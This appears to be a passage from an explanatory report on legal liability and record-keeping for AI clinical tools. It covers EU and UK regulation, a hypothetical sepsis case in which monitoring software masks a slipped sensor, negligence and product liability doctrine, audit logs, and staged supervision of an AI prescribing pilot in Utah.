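An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties. For AI in medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). For stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and education, the new date is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). That list also includes emergency patient triage, so a system that sorts patients in an emergency department might face the earlier date. The Medical Device Regulation still applies to AI medical devices during the delay.

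The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had argued that companies should meet the AI requirements through the device rules instead of under two parallel regimes. Negotiators ultimately exempted industrial AI but not medical devices. A maker can introduce a planned change without a new assessment under the AI Act if the notified body has already assessed that change.

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, makers can certify much stand-alone software themselves as low-risk. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move more software into higher classes, and since 2024 it has tested AI devices with companies and hospitals through its AI Airlock programme. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. NHS organisations must carry out their own clinical safety assessment before introducing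 health software. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

### Who is liable when the system misses sepsis?

In a hypothetical case, a system on a ward combines oxygen readings, the ECG, video and notes. At 02:00, the oxygen sensor slips half off a patient's finger. The software fills the gap with the last good reading and writes that the patient is stable. A worried nurse phones the doctor, who reads the summary and decides not to come. By 08:00 the patient is in septic shock and dies two days later.

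The family would have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional. They have a strong argument, because the nurse's concern was evidence independent of the software. Their claim would be weaker if nobody had been worried and the screen had shown no sign of a fault.

An AI output that shows nothing wrong may give the doctor little legal protection. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI and 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, 73% sided with the patient. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to follow alerts, even though most alerts are false.

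A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, and in England the NHS trust normally pays instead of the doctor. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, which can complicate a claim against the hospital. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it skipped local testing or did nothing about sensor clips that it knew often slipped.

The family could argue that the developer's design was defective because the software treated an old reading as a new one, or that the developer should have warned staff about this. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" under product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot. The developer would probably reply that a trained clinician made the decision, but this defence is weak if the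 clinician could not have known that the reading was old.

FDA clearance would not protect the developer much from claims under state law. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the US Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance generally does not block such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court held that federal approval blocked many of them, but for a device that had passed the FDA's most demanding review.

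A sensor clip that sometimes slips is not necessarily defective. The sensor maker is more exposed to liability if the monitor kept reporting a plausible number without warning that the signal was poor. If the monitor sent a warning and the fusion software ignored it, the fault lies with the software's developer.

Even a clear mistake may not lead to compensation, because the family also has to prove that it caused the death. If 28 of 100 such patients die when treatment starts six hours late, and 20 die when it starts promptly, the delay causes eight deaths. The chance that it caused any one of the 28 deaths is only 8/28, or 29%, and courts usually require more than 50%. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the highest UK court refused to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of survival, although many US states allow such claims in medical cases. Where courts apply the stricter rule, a system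 could cause many deaths through small delays without anyone having to pay compensation.

### Who should bear the cost?

US provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that hospitals should also vet the tools and use them responsibly. She said vendors should keep their products working well over time, which in her experience does not always happen.

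Contracts, however, often move the cost to hospitals. In a 2024 review of US court decisions about software and injuries, Mello and Guha warned that developers may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to shift liability this way, and advised hospitals to negotiate these terms. Decisions about AI itself were still rare. In 2021, Maliha and colleagues discussed more radical options, including a compensation scheme that would pay injured patients without a lawsuit. This would have helped the family in the invented case, but it could weaken the incentive to prevent errors unless companies and hospitals with worse records paid more into the scheme.

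The best argument for placing more responsibility on developers and hospitals is that they can prevent this kind of error. The developer can make the software report a missing reading, and the hospital can check how often sensor clips slip. A doctor can examine the patient, but experiments show that even trained physicians often accept wrong advice, so making the doctor solely liable would do little to prevent further errors. If the developer alone were liable, however, the hospital would have less reason to maintain its sensors and train its staff, so sharing liability makes more sense.

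EU law is shifting more liability to developers. A revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove a defect, the harm and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for a defect that its own later update introduced. If a company fails to comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume the product was defective.

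### What makes an error traceable

All these claims depend on records. In the invented case, each one points to a different party:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor signal and quality warnings | Whether the monitor detected the slipped clip |
| Inputs after the software filled the gaps | Whether it treated an old reading as current |
| Versions of the model, prompt and thresholds | Whether a recent update changed its behaviour |
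| Exact output, and when each person opened it | What the doctor knew at the time of the decision |
| Overrides, with reasons | Whether anyone disagreed, and what happened next |
| Earlier incident reports | Whether the hospital or a supplier already knew of the problem |

Hospitals need to store the model's output, because they may be unable to reproduce it later. They also need to store the inputs as the model received them, which may differ from the patient's chart. For example, the chart might show a gap at 02:00 where the model received an oxygen saturation of 96%.

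Storage is cheap enough to keep the recordings. One ECG lead at 500 samples a second and two bytes a sample takes about 86 MB a day. Video at one megabit a second takes about 11 GB a day per bed, or 6.5 TB a month for 20 beds. Privacy is a bigger obstacle for video. The Korean fall-detection system, for example, deletes its recordings after a day. A compromise would be to keep the previous day's video whenever a patient dies or moves unexpectedly to intensive care, and delete the rest on schedule.

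Legal duties to keep such records have gaps. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, hospitals will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Patients in England normally have three years to bring a claim, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence before a patient makes a claim.

US hospitals have ten working days to report a death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, both to the FDA and to the device's maker. This duty does not cover software that is exempt from the device rules. It also works poorly when the software misses an event, because without an alert, staff may not suspect the software. A hospital can find such cases by checking the system's log after every unexpected death or transfer to intensive care.

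### Supervision that loosens in stages

Good records also allow a hospital or regulator to reduce supervision gradually. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot of this approach, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

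If the physicians find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after the first 100 patients, or 0.6% after 500. This may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm. The same patient numbers would not work for sepsis alerts, because at Emory's rate of 3.5% of encounters, only three or four of the first 100 patients would have sepsis. A hospital should therefore set the size of each stage by the number of septic patients, not the total.

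Looser supervision also changes who can reasonably be held responsible. In Utah's first stage, a physician approves each prescription and shares responsibility for it. In the last stage, clinicians do not review most prescriptions, so the company is the obvious party to hold responsible for a mistake. Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions under an earlier Utah pilot, has malpractice insurance that covers its AI.
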